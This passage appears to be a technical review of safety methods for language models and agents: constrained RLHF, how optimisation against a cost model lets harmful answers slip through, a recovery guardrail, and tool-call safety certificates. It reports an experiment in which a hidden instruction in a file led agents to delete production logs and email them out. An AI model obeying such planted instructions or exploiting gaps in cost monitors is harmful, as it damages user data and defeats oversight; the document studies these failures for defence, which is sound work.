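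The researchers compared methods on Llama-3.2-3B and Qwen-2.5-3B, using 1,024 test prompts. When scored by separate reward and cost models on Llama, the calibrated choice among responses was the best of the methods that don't retrain the model, but Safe RLHF had the best balance overall. When GPT-4o-mini graded the responses, changing the multiplier made almost no difference. The researchers attribute this to the grader, whose helpfulness and harmlessness ratings had a correlation of 0.73, compared with 0.13 for the scoring models. Another possibility is that responses with lower cost scores were not noticeably less harmful.

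### What the limit leaves out

Safe RLHF and its three successors limit the average cost of responses. If 90 responses have a cost of −4 and 10 have a cost of 4, the average is −3.2, well below a limit of zero, even though the cost model classifies a tenth of the responses as harmful. The average also depends on the developer's mix of prompts. If jailbreaks make up 1% of the mix and all of them succeed, the average barely changes, but someone who sends only jailbreaks gets a harmful response every time.

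Most of this work also treats one response as the whole interaction. *Policy Gradient Primal-Dual Method for Safe Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) models a continuing exchange as a constrained Markov decision process with discounted costs, and learns from people's preferences without fitting a reward model. It proves that its two algorithms converge to the best policy at polynomial rates. The constraint still limits the expected total cost, so rare severe failures can remain.

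The second gap is between the cost score and actual harm, and optimisation can widen it. Suppose the cost model misses one harmful response in a hundred, and the reward model scores any full answer above a refusal. If the language model writes one harmful answer to a dangerous request, that answer has a 1% chance of passing the cost model. If the system picks the best-scoring of 20 such answers, the chance that at least one passes is 18%, and with 100 answers it is 63%. Training has a similar effect, because it makes high-scoring responses more likely whether or not the scores are right.

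Safe RLHF partly addresses this by collecting new labels on the latest model's responses, much as the drag-reducing controller improved when its network trained on data from its own closed loop. But the cost model's accuracy on test responses still fell from 95.6% in the first round to 84.5% in the second, when the data began to include successful attacks. The fall may reflect harder prompts as well as a changed policy. In either case, a language model can meet its limit on the cost model's score while the cost model misclassifies about one response in seven.

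### Steering an agent back to safety

An agent is a language model that acts through software, for example by buying goods or changing files. Harm from an agent often arises after several actions, and refusing to act may not prevent it. Pandya, Bland and colleagues (2025), in *From Refusal to Recovery*, therefore built a safety filter for agents that includes a fallback policy. Baheri and Wei (2026), in *Controller-Agnostic Runtime Safety Certificates for Tool-Using AI Agents*, instead restrict which tools an agent may use in each situation.

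| | Recovery guardrail | Reachability certificate |
|---|---|---|
| State | A learned summary of the text the agent has seen and written | A list of true-or-false facts, such as "has write permission" |
| Action | Text, which software or a person turns into an action | A type of tool call, or handing over to a human |
| Failure | A measured outcome crosses a threshold, such as spending over budget | An irreversible harmful event before the task ends |
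| Data needed | A simulator that reports outcomes | Logs of ordinary use and a list of each call's possible results |

The guardrail learns to predict how close the agent will come to failure if it acts as well as it can from now on. Hamilton-Jacobi reachability calculates the same quantity. Looking ahead matters in a shopping task where the agent can remove at most five items from a cart before checkout and the total must not exceed \$50. Suppose the cart holds five items at \$15 and five at \$8, totalling \$115. Removing the five expensive items leaves \$40. If the agent removes one cheap item by mistake, it can still get down to \$47, but after two mistakes the lowest possible total is \$54. The second mistake therefore makes failure certain, even though the agent has three removals left.

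Pandya and colleagues trained a one-billion-parameter model as the guardrail. In a driving simulator, its fallback policy reached the goal safely in 77.3% of runs when it did all the driving from text descriptions. The rate was 85.2% for a version with direct access to the car's true position, and 39.5% for GPT-5 with minimal reasoning and no training on the task. The monitor was weaker. It detected only 56% of the actions from which the fallback policy would fail to recover, so it often intervened too late or not at all.

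In the shopping task, the guardrail kept 7 of 8 carts within budget, the same as GPT-4o and two more than the model it was built from. In another test, it advised a simulated driver played by another language model. Failures fell from 54.7% to 25.4% of runs, with the guardrail giving advice at 62% of steps. When the driver listened only to advice that sounded urgent, failures fell from 67.8% to 57.1%. The researchers gave the guardrail the correct steering action in the driving tests, so the results measure its ability to persuade the driver but not its ability to choose the right action.

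The same guardrail worked with language models of different sizes without retraining. There is no proof that it is safe, because its estimates come from a neural network. It also requires a simulator that predicts harm reliably and a definition of failure that is fixed before training.

### Certifying the tools instead of the model

Baheri and Wei observe that a file system responds to a "delete" command the same way whichever model sends it. Their method therefore estimates what tool calls do without assuming anything about how the agent chooses them.

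1. Describe the situation by a short list of facts, and list the possible results of each tool call.
2. Use logs to estimate the probability of each result, with an error margin. If there are too few records of a call in some situation, allow any probabilities at all.
3. Calculate the chance of irreversible harm within $T$ calls, assuming the worst permitted choices by the agent and the worst probabilities within the margins.
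4. While that chance is above the accepted risk, forbid one more call in one situation. Handing over to a human always stays available.

With $\mathcal{D}(s)$ as the calls permitted in state $s$ and $\mathcal{P}(s,a)$ as the probabilities within the margin for call $a$, the third step computes

$$V_k(s) = \max_{a\in\mathcal{D}(s)}\ \max_{p\in\mathcal{P}(s,a)}\ \sum_{s'} p(s')\,V_{k-1}(s'),$$

where $V$ is 1 in harmful states and $k$ is the number of calls left. With 95% confidence in the logs, $V_T$ at the starting state bounds the risk for every agent that keeps to the permitted calls.

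The margins are wide. Suppose there are 96 combinations of state and call to estimate. One call has two possible results, one of them harmful, and it caused no harm in 4,000 logged uses. The method still allows for a 3.2% chance of harm each time that call is used.

On an artificial grid with known probabilities, one certificate gave a risk of 7.2%, while the true worst case was 0.9%. The researchers repeated the procedure with 100 new sets of logs at each of two sample sizes, and the true risk was below the certified value every time.

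They also built a file-system sandbox in which an agent had to get confirmation before changing production files. The logs came from 4,000 episodes of a scripted agent that never did anything dangerous. A method that assumed the estimated probabilities were exact certified that there was zero risk, but an adversarial agent then caused harm every time. The new filter blocked the dangerous calls because the logs contained no evidence about them, and it forbade only 4.2% of the combinations.

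The researchers then tested the filter with language models. In about a quarter of episodes, a file contained a hidden instruction to delete the production logs and email them out. The table gives results for the scripted agent and three sizes of Qwen2.5, each over 150 episodes.

| Agent | Unsafe: without, with filter | Task completed: without, with filter |
|---|---|---|
| Scripted | 0%, 0% | 99.3%, 99.3% |
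| 1.5 billion parameters | 70.7%, 0% | 0%, 0% |
| 3 billion parameters | 78.7%, 0% | 3.3%, 38.7% |
| 7 billion parameters | 20.7%, 0% | 55.3%, 55.3% |

The middle-sized model did better with the filter because the filter blocked its premature calls to change permissions, and the model then went back for the confirmation it had skipped. None of the 1,050 episodes across the seven agents tested was unsafe, so the average risk is below 0.29% with 95% confidence.

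### Whether text and tool calls describe the state well enough

These guarantees need a state that contains everything relevant to what happens next. Tool use has an advantage here because software often records the important facts exactly, such as whether a permission is present or a payment has gone out. The certificate also assumes the worst possible agent, so a more capable model can cause harm only through effects that the list of facts and results leaves out. The driving results suggest that text can contain enough information even for physical tasks, since the guardrail came within 8 percentage points of the version given the car's true position.

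The main objection is that nobody can confirm that the list of facts is complete. Baheri and Wei tested whether earlier events still affected the next state once the listed facts were known. When they removed the fact recording confirmation, the test detected a problem in 4 of the 7 cases it could check. It found none with the full list, but they stress that such a test can only show that a list is incomplete.

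Omitting even a little relevant history from the state can also raise the bound on risk substantially. If earlier events can shift the probabilities of the next state by a total of $\eta$, the bound rises by up to $T\eta/2$. In the sandbox, with $T = 10$, the largest measured shift was 0.08, which chance alone could produce. If a shift of that size were real, it would add 40 percentage points to the bound, eight times the accepted risk of 5%.

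Longer lists of true-or-false facts bring back the scaling problem of grids. Twenty facts give about a million possible states, and the logs must cover the ones the agent visits. Some tool calls are also hard to classify. A call that runs a program the agent has just written could do almost anything, so the filter must either forbid it or rely on a further check of the program, and that check may be wrong. An email may be harmless or disastrous depending on its wording and its reader, whose response may change with the sender. Baheri and Wei exclude environments that adapt to the agent in this way.

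Tool use seems to provide a good enough state for these methods when an agent has a few well-defined tools and the harm to prevent is a specific recorded event, such as an unauthorised deletion. A chatbot's advice does not meet these conditions, because the harm depends on what a person does after the conversation, which neither the transcript nor the logs record.
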